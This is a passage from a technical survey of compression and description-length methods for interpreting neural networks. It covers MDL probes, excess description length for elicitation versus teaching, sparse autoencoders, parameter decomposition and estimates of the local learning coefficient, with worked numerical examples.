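| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

With the word embeddings, which ignore context, the probe was more accurate on the arbitrary tags but needed far more bits to learn them. The real tags had shorter code lengths in all ten probe designs tested on these embeddings, but higher accuracy in only two. Code length also consistently separated the first and second layers, whereas their order by accuracy changed with the random seed.

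Voita and Titov got similar results from a variational code, a form of two-part code that sends the probe's weights and uses fewer bits for those whose exact values matter little. The method also removes unnecessary units from the probe. The probe of the first layer kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers when it learned the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 when it learned the arbitrary ones.

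Part of the difference between real and arbitrary tags has nothing to do with ELMo. A vocabulary of 40,000 words with random tags worth 4 bits each would take 160,000 bits to transmit, whatever network the sender used. It is more informative to compare two networks on the same labels, since the difference in code length then measures how much more one of them helps. Voita and Titov did this by replacing ELMo's weights above the embeddings with random ones. Again in thousands of bits, with accuracy in brackets:

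| Task | Embeddings alone | First layer, random weights | First layer, trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 462 (91.3%) | 294 (95.7%) | 192 (97.8%) |
| Types of phrase | 1,149 (75.9%) | 1,081 (77.6%) | 570 (86.4%) |
| Grammatical relations | 175 (80.9%) | 106 (90.3%) | 74 (94.0%) |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 60 (89.9%) | 65 (90.7%) | 51 (92.9%) |

For parts of speech, the trained layer saved 270,000 bits compared with the embeddings. The random layer saved 168,000 of those bits by mixing in information from neighbouring words, so the remaining 102,000 depend on training. For types of phrase, almost all of the saving depends on training.

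Voita and Titov argue that accuracy hides such differences. This is less clear here than in the control tasks, because the differences also appear in the error rates. On parts of speech, the random layer made about twice as many errors as the trained one (4.3% against 2.2%), while its code was only about 1.5 times as long.

More recent work seems to have adopted both methods without re-examining them much. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses control tasks to check that its part-of-speech probes aren't just memorising words. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) both list the prequential code as a standard way to compute code lengths for neural networks, in nearly identical passages that credit Voita and Titov.

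Neither method shows that a network uses the information a probe finds. In the parentheses task, a short code for "the closing parentheses outnumbered the opening ones at some point" would show that this fact is easy to read from the activations, but the network might still answer by comparing the total counts.

### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

Fine-tuning is the further training of a network that has already learned from a large body of data. Two language models may both fail at a task before fine-tuning and succeed after it, even though one already had the ability and the other had to learn it. The difference matters for safety because someone with few resources could bring out a dangerous ability that a model already has.

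To measure it, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the final network's loss on new data from the prequential code. For n training labels and a final test loss of L_test, the excess description length (EDL) is

EDL = L_preq − n × L_test

Suppose the quick and slow learners both end with a test loss of 0.05 bits per label, while the network trained on random labels still does no better than chance on new inputs.

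| Measure in bits | Quick learner | Slow learner | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code length | 180 | 430 | 1,000 |
| Regret | 160 | 410 | 980 |
| EDL | 130 | 380 | 0 |

The regret is largest for the random labels because it includes whatever the network memorised. EDL counts only what helps with new inputs, so it is zero for these labels.

Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL cannot be negative on average if no training step is expected to increase the loss on new data. Each label is new to the network when the sender encodes it, so the expected number of bits needed to encode it is the network's current loss on new data. On average, EDL is therefore the sum, over all the labels, of this loss minus the loss at the end of training. Training for too long can increase the loss on new data. A network that memorises random labels and then guesses confidently on new inputs can have a test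 loss above 1 bit, which makes its EDL negative.

A network can improve a lot and still have a low EDL. Both learners reduced their loss by 0.95 bits per label, but the quick learner's EDL is only 0.13 bits per label because most of its improvement came early. Donoway and colleagues associate elicitation with a large improvement and a small EDL. An EDL near zero can also mean that training achieved nothing, so EDL is useful only alongside the improvement.

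### What the toy models predict

Donoway and colleagues use several simple models to predict how EDL should behave. In one, a learner chooses among m possible rules, and a single example can eliminate all but one. They claim that an example with k possible labels then adds log2 k bits to EDL while removing log2 m bits of uncertainty. But their assumptions require both that exactly one rule predicts the observed label and that m/k rules predict each label. Both can hold only if m = k, which makes the two amounts equal.

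A yes-or-no label conveys at most one bit on average, but an unexpected one can convey more. If seven of eight equally likely rules predict "no" and the answer is "yes", the label conveys log2 8 = 3 bits and identifies the rule. This simple model illustrates how one example could be enough for a network that already has a few suitable abilities and only has to select one.

In another model, a task consists of K separate concepts, and one example is enough to learn each. Every concept costs Δ extra bits when it first appears. After n random examples, the network has seen about K(1 − e^(−n/K)) concepts, so these extra costs total about KΔ(1 − e^(−n/K)). The test loss still includes Δe^(−n/K) for the concepts it hasn't seen. Subtracting n times this amount gives

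EDL ≈ KΔ(1 − e^(−n/K)) − nΔe^(−n/K)

EDL per example rises until n is about 1.79K, when the network has seen about 83% of the concepts, and then falls. Donoway and colleagues regard an initial rise as a sign of teaching and a steady fall as a sign of elicitation.

The shape of the curve is not a reliable sign by itself, because EDL per example rises at first for any ability learned gradually. If the loss falls in a straight line from L0 to zero over N examples, EDL per example after n examples is L0 × n/(2N) until n reaches N, and L0 × N/(2n) after that. An ability that takes 5 examples to learn and one that takes 5,000 therefore follow the same curve on different scales, but an experiment that starts with 10 examples would show a rise only for the second.

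Two further models show how EDL can mislead. A rule that saves 1 bit on 1% of inputs improves the average loss by 0.01 bits, so EDL may be tiny for a rare but important ability. Learning the required answer format can also produce a change early in training that looks like a new ability, so Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens that contain the answer.

### Evidence from language models

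Donoway and colleagues also preview experiments with language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Teaching a model a relevant skill beforehand, such as multiplication written with an operator, reduced the information it later needed by a factor of 10 to 100. This is better evidence than a difference between two tasks, because the researchers changed what the model knew. *Bits That Count* likewise reports that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and that a few bits from one example are often enough to elicit much of a model's best performance.

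*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. This gives a firmer limit on what training supplied, because 100 parameters at 32 bits each hold at most 3,200 bits, however they were trained. Any other information the model needed for that improvement must already have been in its weights.

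A small EDL is more informative than a large one. If a model improves greatly with a small EDL, the fine-tuning labels supplied little information. A large EDL may mean that the model lacked the ability, but a poorly chosen learning rate could also produce one.

A small EDL does not establish that the model already had the complete ability, because it may have had the parts and needed only a short rule for combining them. Whether to call this elicitation or teaching is partly a matter of definition, and the number of bits is more informative than either label. EDL also does not show which mechanism the network learned, since either an algorithm or a collection of heuristics can improve its predictions.

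### When the observer has limited computation

The measures so far count bits but not the computation needed to run an explanation. Finzi and colleagues account for this computation with epiplexity, a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computation can extract from data. Among models that run within a fixed computation limit, they choose the one that gives the shortest two-part code. Epiplexity is the length of that model in bits, and time-bounded entropy is the number of bits needed to encode the data given the model.

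Limiting an observer's compute can lengthen the shortest description they can find for the same data. For example, a pseudorandom generator expands a short secret seed into a long string. With unlimited compute, an observer can find the seed by trying every possibility, and can then describe a million bits of output with little more than the generator and the seed. An observer who lacks the seed and has limited time can't do better than treat the output as random, so they need a million bits to describe it. Nearly all of those bits are time-bounded entropy, because the output has no structure that this observer could learn.

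The limit on computation can also make a longer explanation preferable to a shorter one. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. With unlimited computation, those rules are the best model because they predict every later state exactly. An observer who can't run them for enough steps may predict better by learning which patterns recur and how they move and collide. That description is longer than the rules, so it has higher epiplexity, but it is faster to use.

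The same trade-off applies to explanations of networks. A network with only a few layers may be unable to run a short algorithm that takes many steps, but able to run a longer set of heuristics that takes fewer. Comparing the two explanations by length alone would then favour the one that the network could not carry out. Taking running time into account also resolves the puzzle about AlphaZero, whose weights have a short description, its training program. Running that program takes an enormous amount of computation, so a strict enough limit on running time rules out the short description.

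Epiplexity can be roughly estimated as the area between the loss curve and the final loss. This area is 130 bits for the quick learner and 380 for the slow one. For a more rigorous estimate, Finzi and colleagues train one network to imitate another and add up the differences between their predictions during training. They developed epiplexity for choosing training data and caution that a high value does not guarantee success on any particular new task.

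### The same weights with different scores

All of these measures are description lengths, but none is data-independent. The starting network and its training procedure serve as the reference language, and changing either changes the number of bits. Donoway and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line with two learning rates, one ten times the other. Both runs can end at the same line, but the run with the lower rate has higher losses along the way and therefore a higher EDL.

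The code length also depends on the order of the data. Shuffling independent examples doesn't change the expected code length, but each order gives a somewhat different total, so Donoway and colleagues advise using the same order throughout a comparison or averaging over several. Deliberate reordering can have larger effects. Finzi and colleagues note that language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse, although the text contains the same total information either way by Shannon's definition.

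Calculating the regret or EDL of a training run requires the starting weights, the data in their original order and the training procedure, so the final weights alone are not enough. Probing requires less, because the network stays fixed and only the probe learns, but it still needs labelled inputs and someone to decide which property to look for.

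## Choosing between decompositions of a network by their coding cost

Unlike a probe, which tests for one property chosen in advance, a decomposition divides a network's activations or parameters into parts that people can study separately. There is usually more than one way to do this.

A layer that copies two numbers, x and y, to its output can have its weights divided in more than one way. One division has a part that copies x and a part that copies y. Another has a part that outputs the average of x and y in both places, and a part that adds half their difference in one place and subtracts it in the other. Both pairs add up to the same weights, so the weights alone favour neither division. If every input contains a zero, as in (3, 0) or (0, 5), the copying parts give the shorter description, because only one of them does anything on each input. If the two numbers are always equal or opposite,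 as in (3, 3) or (5, −5), the averaging and difference parts give the shorter description for the same reason.

Researchers use coding cost to choose between decompositions of a network. Some count the bits needed to describe the network's activations, and others count the bits needed to describe its parameters. They ultimately want a short description of the network's computation.

### Describing activations

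A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite another network's activations as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. Its encoder determines which features are active and how strongly, and its decoder adds up their directions to approximate the original activations.

Training usually rewards sparsity, meaning a low number of active features per input, written L0. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argue that sparsity alone favours ever wider dictionaries. In the extreme, every activation pattern has a feature of its own, so only one is active at a time and the SAE has become a lookup table. They propose minimising the total description length instead. A sender transmits the active features for each input and, once, the decoder that turns them back into activations. If each strength takes B bits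 and the dictionary has D features, the cost per input is at most about

DL ≲ L0 × (B + log2 D)

The log2 D bits specify which feature is active, so widening the dictionary now increases the description length. The formula omits the decoder because the decoder's length doesn't grow with the amount of data.

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply this to one layer of GPT-2, an early language model whose activations consist of 768 numbers per token, with 7 bits for each number:

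| Description | L0 | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| The activations themselves | 768 | None needed | 5,376 |
| One feature for every possible 128-token sequence | 1 | 50,257^128 | 2,006 |

The 13,993 bits reported for the last row come from multiplying 7 by log2 D (about 1,999), but the formula adds them. The SAE still has the lowest total.

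A dictionary that works as a lookup table needs entries only for activations that actually occur. With one entry for each of a billion tokens, an index takes 30 bits, and the formula gives just 37 bits per token. But the formula leaves out the decoder, which adds 5,376 bits per token because each entry is used for only one token. At the same precision, the SAE's decoder takes about 134 million bits, or 0.13 bits per token. Description length therefore penalises memorisation only if it includes the dictionary, or if the dictionary also has to work on new data.

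The other weakness is that the descriptions differ in accuracy. The SAE captures 93% of the variance in the activations, and Ayonrinde and colleagues call the comparison slightly unfair for this reason. If we accept the same 7% error when sending the activations directly, an ideal code needs at most ½ × log2(1/0.07) ≈ 1.9 bits per number, or about 1,470 bits per token, which removes most of the SAE's apparent saving. This figure and the SAE's 1,405 are both upper limits, so they don't establish which description is shorter.

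### Features that make sense separately

A short code can be unreadable, so Ayonrinde and colleagues also require independent additivity. If z1, z2 and so on are the active features and e is the explanation, then

e(z1 + z2 + …) ≈ e(z1) + e(z2) + …

A decomposition should let anyone who understands each feature separately also understand them together, because a dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs and nobody could study how each pair interacts. A decoder that adds up feature directions meets this requirement.

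Independent additivity also affects the bit count, because the features' code lengths then add up. Suppose features A and B are each active on 10% of inputs, independently of each other. Sending them separately takes 2 × H(0.1) ≈ 0.938 bits per input. A wider dictionary could have three features, for "only A", "only B" and "both". Sparsity favours this dictionary, which has 0.19 active features per input on average instead of 0.20, but description length favours the original two features, because the three take 2 × H(0.09) + H(0.01) ≈ 0.954 bits. If A and B instead occur together on 8% of inputs, the three features take 0.685 bits, and description length favours them as well.

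This preference depends on coding each feature separately. Coding all the features jointly would take the same number of bits with either dictionary, because each set of features determines the other.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the approach on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different widths and sparsities to the same mean squared error of 0.0150 on test images. They rounded the feature strengths to about 5 bits each, which changed the error by only about 0.0001, and calculated each SAE's description length from the entropy of its features.

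Narrow dictionaries needed many active features, which looked like small fragments of digits. Very wide dictionaries needed few active features, but these looked like whole digits from the dataset, and specifying which were active took many bits. A dictionary of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits share. This comparison is fairer than the one for GPT-2 because the dictionaries have matching errors. But the dictionaries describe images rather than a network's activations, and the only evidence that strokes are the right parts is that they look right to people.

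### Describing parameters

Activations are the results of a network's computation, while the parameters carry it out. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, therefore divide the parameters themselves. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), writes the network's full list of weights θ* as a sum of components P_1, P_2 and so on, each a list of the same length. A component can involve many neurons and several layers. Three losses shape the components:

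- **Faithfulness** is the mean squared difference between θ* and the sum of the components.
- **Minimality** rewards using few components per input. APD estimates how much each component contributes to the output, runs the network with only the top contributors, and penalises any difference from the original output.
- **Simplicity** penalises active components whose matrices have a high rank, which is the number of independent directions a matrix acts on. A matrix with 768 rows and columns has 589,824 entries, but 1,536 numbers are enough to specify one of rank one. Rank changes in jumps, so the loss uses a smooth substitute, the sum of the matrix's singular values raised to a power below 1.

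Together, the losses approximate the length of a description of the components that the network uses on an average input.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose parts they had identified beforehand. One kind compresses 5 inputs into 2 dimensions, or 40 into 10, and then reconstructs them. The expected components are the columns of the network's weight matrix, one per input. APD found components that pointed in almost the same directions as these columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 in the smaller network and 0.996 in the larger (1 is a perfect match). Their lengths were 89% and 94% of the originals. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to divide a matrix, could have found at most 2 components in the smaller network and 10 in the larger.

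Another network computes 100 functions, one per input, with only 50 neurons. APD found a component for each function. Removing half of the components had little effect if those for the active inputs were kept, but caused large errors when those were removed. Some components also partly computed a second function. This was more common when Braun and colleagues spread the 50 neurons over two layers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), a summary by Apollo Research, the safety organisation behind the work, adds that the results required a lot of tuning.

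These tests are not fully independent of APD, because Braun and colleagues justify treating the columns as the true parts by arguing that they are faithful, minimal and simple, which are the properties that APD optimises. Recovering the columns shows that the optimisation works, but it is weaker evidence that these properties identify mechanisms in other networks.

### From toy networks to a language model

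Later methods changed both the components and the tests. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced smaller subcomponents, each a rank-one part of a single weight matrix. It trains a separate network to predict which subcomponents matter for each input, and tests those predictions with random ablations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes another method, local loss landscape decomposition, which reconstructs gradients for individual inputs instead of the weights.

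Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the stochastic method to a whole language model. Their version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at every position in the text. It then multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g) × r, with r anywhere between 0 and 1.

A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays at full strength. One with g = 0 can take any strength, and the output should hardly change whichever it takes. The objective has five terms:

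| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output when r is random |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output when an optimiser picks the most damaging r |
| Importance minimality | The sum of g^p over all subcomponents, where p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that matter on many inputs |
| Remainder | The squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents |

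The frequency term can be justified by counting the bits needed to specify a subcomponent's weights. An error in these weights does more total damage if the network uses the subcomponent more often, so frequently used subcomponents need more precise weights. Bushnaq and colleagues estimate that the necessary precision grows with the logarithm of the number of uses. For s uses, the penalty is about s × log2(1 + s). One subcomponent with 1,000 uses has a penalty of about 9,970, while two with 500 uses each have a combined penalty of about 8,970. This difference makes VPD more likely to split a subcomponent that does two unrelated jobs.

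The terms that reward few and rarely used subcomponents would also reward a lookup table. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition with one component for each training input, which reproduces the network's output on that input alone. An extra component that never counts as important makes the sum equal the original weights. Only one component is active at a time, and each has just one use, but none of them reveals anything about how the network works. This decomposition would fail the ablation tests, which require the output to stay the same when unimportant components are included in any combination and at any strength. The components for all the other inputs count as unimportant, and some combinations of them would change the output.

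Requiring complete robustness would be too strict. A network may contain many inactive circuits whose small errors normally cancel. An optimiser could remove only the circuits with negative errors, which would make harmless circuits look important. Bushnaq and colleagues have not settled how much robustness is enough.

VPD was applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents remained in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each position in the text. The original model's loss was 2.71. The loss rose to 2.84 with random ablations and to 2.94 with only the important subcomponents. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training.

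The model had limited robustness to the most damaging ablations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents. After 20 steps of searching for such ablations, the KL divergence between the original and ablated models' predictions was 0.83 (identical predictions give zero). After 160 steps it was 25, so some of these ablations destroy the model's behaviour.

Varying how many subcomponents VPD could use gave better evidence that they aren't arbitrary. With between half and four times the original number available, VPD always ended with 6,500 to 7,000 that were active at least once per million tokens. By contrast, when transcoders, which replace a layer with a wider one whose features are sparse, were given more features, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

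### Why short parameters may not mean a short computation

Bushnaq and colleagues write that the description length of the parameters used on an input is "merely a proxy measure" for the description length of the computation. Two simple subcomponents may still interact in a complicated way when the network applies a nonlinear function to their combined output. 205 subcomponents form about 21,000 pairs, and the objective doesn't count the bits needed to describe how each pair interacts. Early results suggest that the interactions may be simpler than in the worst case.

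Rank can also understate how complex a part is. In one theoretical construction, eight separate circuits add up to a matrix of rank one, so by rank alone they look like one simple part. The frequency term addresses this case, but Bushnaq and colleagues say there may be others. No general measure of a part's computational simplicity exists yet. They also draw graphs of how strongly subcomponents influence one another, but caution that one couldn't calculate the model's output from such a graph.

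### The network, or the network and its data

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether a sparse decomposition compresses anything. Sceptics point out that an SAE makes the description of a network longer. The decoder for the GPT-2 layer contains about 19 million numbers, whereas the layer itself has about 7 million weights. They argue that if the aim is a shorter description, one could train a smaller network instead.

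Defenders reply that the description should cover the network together with its dataset. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, and the computations it performs then depend on which features are in the input. A full account has to list what happens on each input, so it is much longer than a description of the network alone. Reusable parts shorten the account, because a new input often combines parts already described. A smaller network with the same performance wouldn't shorten it, since it would presumably pack the same computations into fewer weights.

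The VPD results fit this view. The 10,000 subcomponents in use contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on which matrices they belong to, compared with 28 million in the weights they describe, so they don't clearly shorten the description of the whole network. But the 205 subcomponents that matter at a given position contain fewer than 0.8 million numbers, so any clear saving is in describing how the network processes individual inputs.

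Sceptics object that "parts", "active" and "compress" are not precisely defined here, and that the choice of allowed parts largely determines the result. Defenders concede that they have no formal definition. Another participant suggested using formal proofs about the network's behaviour on the dataset, because a proof has a definite length.

The sceptics' objection is serious. Anyone who has both the network and the dataset can calculate every activation, so an unrestricted code needs no further bits to describe what happens on each input. A decomposition saves bits only if the code does not allow running the network. This restriction is reasonable because running a network doesn't explain it, but the restriction is a choice of reference language and needs to be stated.

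Bushnaq and colleagues make such a choice explicit when they group subcomponents into larger components. They minimise

Σ s_i × (log2 k + α × r_i)

where k is the number of components, s_i is how often component i matters, and r_i is its total rank. The log2 k bits identify a component for someone who already has the whole dictionary. The other term is the cost of sending the component's matrices to someone who sees only one input, and α sets the weight of that cost.

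The grouping depends heavily on α. Merging two rank-one subcomponents that matter equally often shortens the total code length if the probability that one matters when the other does is above 2α / (log2 k + 2α), where k is the number of components. For k = 10,000, this threshold is 13% with α = 1 and 60% with α = 10. Two people who agree on every measurement but choose different values of α could therefore group the subcomponents differently. Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune α carefully.

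### When a difference in cost is informative

A lower coding cost favours one decomposition over another only if both describe the same thing, in the same code, with the same reconstruction error. These conditions are hard to meet when comparing VPD with transcoders. A transcoder feature may write to several layers, while a VPD subcomponent belongs to one matrix, so counting active parts does not put the two in the same code. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore used three different counts, including the number of active parameters. VPD had the lower loss for a given count by all three.

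But VPD was trained to match the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to match the activations at each layer. When both methods were trained and evaluated on the same objective, VPD no longer had a consistent lead, although it handled evaluation on an objective it wasn't trained for better than the transcoders did. So its original advantage reflected both what each method had learned to reconstruct and how it divided the network.

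Even a fair comparison of decompositions depends on the inputs. A weight matrix has many possible decompositions, and *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) uses activations to narrow them down. Each component becomes active together with one feature of the activations, and the active components must reproduce the matrix's output. The paper tests this on one matrix in each of three language models, with an average of 32 active components per token.

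In a test on Gemma-2-2B, another language model tried to identify which of five examples didn't belong to a component. It succeeded 62% of the time with their components and 20% with VPD's, which is no better than chance. These scores measure how coherent the components are, so they don't show which decomposition takes fewer bits.

Using activations narrows the choice by adding information about which inputs the network receives, which the weights don't contain. Bushnaq and colleagues propose saving computation by applying VPD to a subset of the data, which would recover only the subcomponents relevant to that subset. The decomposition with the lowest coding cost on ordinary text may therefore omit, or divide differently, a mechanism that the network uses only on rare inputs.

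## Measuring complexity from the shape of the loss

A list of a network's weights is shorter if the weights don't have to be exact. If rounding a weight to one decimal place barely changes the loss, the list can leave out its other digits. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how much more precision the weights need as the tolerated loss falls. Unlike surprise accounting or a decomposition, it doesn't require anyone to write down an explanation or divide the network into parts.

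### Why counting parameters fails

The number of parameters is a poor measure of complexity because many settings of the weights can compute the same function. For example, a network that multiplies its input x by two weights, a and b, outputs a × b × x. It computes 6x whether a = 2 and b = 3 or a = 1 and b = 6. Although the network has two parameters, the function it computes depends only on their product.

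Larger networks have the same kind of freedom. In networks whose neurons set negative values to zero, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output. If all the outgoing weights are zero, the incoming ones can take any value. Two networks of the same size can have different amounts of this freedom, which the parameter count doesn't measure.

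Classical measures of complexity assume that a model is regular, meaning that different parameters always give different predictions and the loss rises quadratically in every direction away from the best parameters. Neural networks are not regular. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for non-regular models, and *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted the theory's central quantity to individual trained networks.

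### The volume of nearly equally good weights

Let L(w) be the average loss of a network with weights w over a distribution of inputs, and let the trained weights w* be a local minimum of this loss. V(ε) is the volume of the weights near w* whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m = 1 the logarithm disappears, and the volume is proportional to ε^λ.

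Three small examples show how λ depends on the shape of the loss:

- **w².** The excess loss is below ε when |w| < √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.
- **w⁴.** The condition is now |w| < ε^(1/4). The interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. The loss is flatter near its minimum, so more weights are good enough.
- **w₁²w₂².** The loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the good weights form a cross along the two axes. In the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the condition |w₁w₂| < √ε holds on an area of 4√ε × (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)). This gives λ = 1/2 again, but with an extra logarithm, so m = 2.

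For any product of even powers, the highest power determines λ, and m is the number of weights raised to that power. Watanabe's theory extends this to more complicated losses by changing variables until the loss becomes such a product, and correcting for how the change stretches the volume.

When the loss is a sum of squares, each weight adds 1/2 to λ. For w₁² + w₂², the weights with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. A regular model with d parameters therefore has λ = d/2 at every minimum, so λ depends only on the parameter count. In a singular model, λ can be much lower than d/2 and can differ from one minimum to another.

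Lau and colleagues also interpret λ in bits. Specifying a region that fills a fraction f of the space takes −log2 f bits, so each time ε halves, we need about λ more bits. If weights range from −1 to 1 and the tolerance ε is 2^(−20), about one in a million, specifying the region takes 10 bits for the loss w² and 5 bits for w⁴.

A steeper bowl does not change λ. For 100w², the interval is ten times shorter than for w² at every tolerance, which adds a fixed 3.3 bits. Lau and colleagues prove that λ also stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of variables, such as the doubling and halving above. Such a change can still alter the constant c, which can matter a great deal at any tolerance used in practice, like the constant in the invariance theorem for description lengths.

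### What a difference in λ is worth

In Bayesian learning, one starts with a probability distribution over all possible weights and updates it on n training examples. The final probability of a small region around w* is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy:

F = n × L_n(w*) + λ × log n + smaller terms

L_n is the average loss on the n examples. The first term is the length of the labels when the network encodes them, and the second is the length of the description of the weights, so the formula has the form of a two-part code. Using base-2 logarithms throughout gives the total length in bits.

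If two networks make the same predictions, their first terms are equal, and the one with the higher λ needs Δλ × log2 n more bits, where Δλ is the difference in λ. With a million examples, a difference of 1 adds about 20 bits, which makes the simpler region a million times more probable. A difference of 1/4 adds about 5 bits, a factor of about 32.

If the networks predict differently, which one is more probable can depend on the amount of data. Suppose one network has a λ that is lower by 10 but a loss that is higher by 0.001 bits per example. With n examples, the lower λ gives it an advantage of 10 × log2 n bits, and the higher loss gives it a disadvantage of 0.001 × n bits. This simpler network is more probable up to about 174,000 examples, after which the more accurate one is.

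Small differences in λ are less reliable because the formula leaves out some terms, including −(m − 1) × log log n. With a million examples, raising the multiplicity m by one saves 3.8 bits, nearly as much as lowering λ by 0.2. Murfet and Troiani (2025) apply the theory to computer programs in *Programs as Singularities* and expect such terms to matter there. The formula is also a theorem about Bayesian learning, so it doesn't establish whether ordinary training favors the same solutions.

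### Estimating λ near the trained weights

Nobody knows the exact λ of a typical neural network, and measuring a volume in millions of dimensions directly is impractical. Lau and colleagues instead let the weights wander at random near w* and record how much the loss rises on average:

estimate of λ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − L_n(w*))

The sampler should visit weights w with a probability proportional to

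exp(−nβ × L_n(w) − (γ/2) × |w − w*|²)

The first part favours low loss, and the second keeps the sampler near w*. Without the second part, the formula gives the right answer for the small examples. The average of nβ × w² under this distribution is exactly 1/2 when the excess loss is w², and the average of nβ × w⁴ is exactly 1/4 when the excess loss is w⁴.

Computing the loss on the whole dataset at every step would be too expensive, so the usual sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, uses small batches. Each step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on one batch, pulls them slightly back towards w*, and adds random noise. The experimenter has to choose several settings:

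- β determines how strongly the sampler avoids high loss. The theory recommends 1/log n.
- γ is the strength of the pull towards w*. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) advises setting it so that the sampler can explore the whole minimum but not reach neighbouring ones.
- The step size also determines the amount of noise. Steps that are too large make the sampler unstable, and steps that are too small leave it close to where it started.
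- The number of steps has to be large enough for the average loss to settle, and the experimenter usually discards the first ones.

The best check on the estimator uses deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row. They can compute only what a single matrix could, but their loss has a complicated shape, and its exact λ is known. Lau and colleagues found that their estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters, including when they found the minimum by ordinary training.

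They also trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to a lower estimated λ and higher test accuracy. Most of the training losses fell to zero, so training loss could not distinguish these networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that λ can differ between networks with similar training losses. But nobody knows the true λ of ResNet18, so Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates only between networks that share most of their context.

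### How the estimates go wrong

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated λ for Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The estimates were only in the hundreds, which they consider unrealistic.

The pull towards w* may be part of the reason. They set nβ to 30 and γ to 300. For a single weight with an excess loss of a × w², perfect sampling with these settings would give an estimate of ½ × a/(a + 5). The true value is 1/2 for any positive a, but the estimate is 1/12 when a = 1 and about 0.48 when a = 100. Directions in which the loss rises slowly therefore add almost nothing to the estimate, although they contribute fully to λ.

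Changing β also changes the estimates, which shouldn't happen in theory. Urdshals and colleagues could not use the recommended value of 1/log n because it was too small to give stable estimates in their setting. They describe β as controlling the resolution at which the sampler measures the loss, and say that nobody fully understands its effect. They therefore compared estimates only between points in one model's training, using the same settings.

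The sampler is not guaranteed to be accurate here. The theorems about it assume very long runs and steps that gradually shrink, along with other conditions that neural networks don't always meet. The Pythia estimates used four runs of 100 or 200 steps each, and a single estimate for the largest model still took about 3.5 hours on a powerful GPU. If the trained weights w* are not a minimum, the sampler may also find weights with a lower loss, and the formula can then give a negative number even though λ is always positive.

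*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes measuring the volume at a fixed tolerance instead, which takes only a few samples and avoids waiting for the sampler to settle. But this volume is a different quantity from λ. It includes the constant that λ leaves out, and it changes when one rescales the weights.

Because of these problems, a difference between two estimates helps someone compare two explanations only if it persists under other reasonable settings. A difference that appears at one value of γ and vanishes at another may only reflect how far the sampler could move.

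### Predicting how far a network can be compressed

Urdshals and colleagues tested the estimates against how much a network can be compressed before its loss rises too far, which is easier to measure. They first proved a link between λ and a two-part code. In this code, a sender and a receiver agree on a finite list of probability distributions that the network can represent, chosen so that every other distribution it can represent is within ε of one on the list. If a large volume of weights produces nearly the same distribution, that distribution gets a short codeword. The sender transmits one codeword and then the data.

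A finer list contains a better match for the data, but each codeword is longer. The best spacing is proportional to 1/n, since n examples can't justify a finer distinction. Setting ε = 1/n in the volume formula gives codewords of about λ × log n. Compared with the code of someone who knew the true distribution from the start, the two-part code is therefore longer by

λ × log n − (m − 1) × log log n + a bounded amount

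The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly. Urdshals and colleagues consider the independence assumption a serious weakness for language, although one can treat each long chunk of training text as a separate example.

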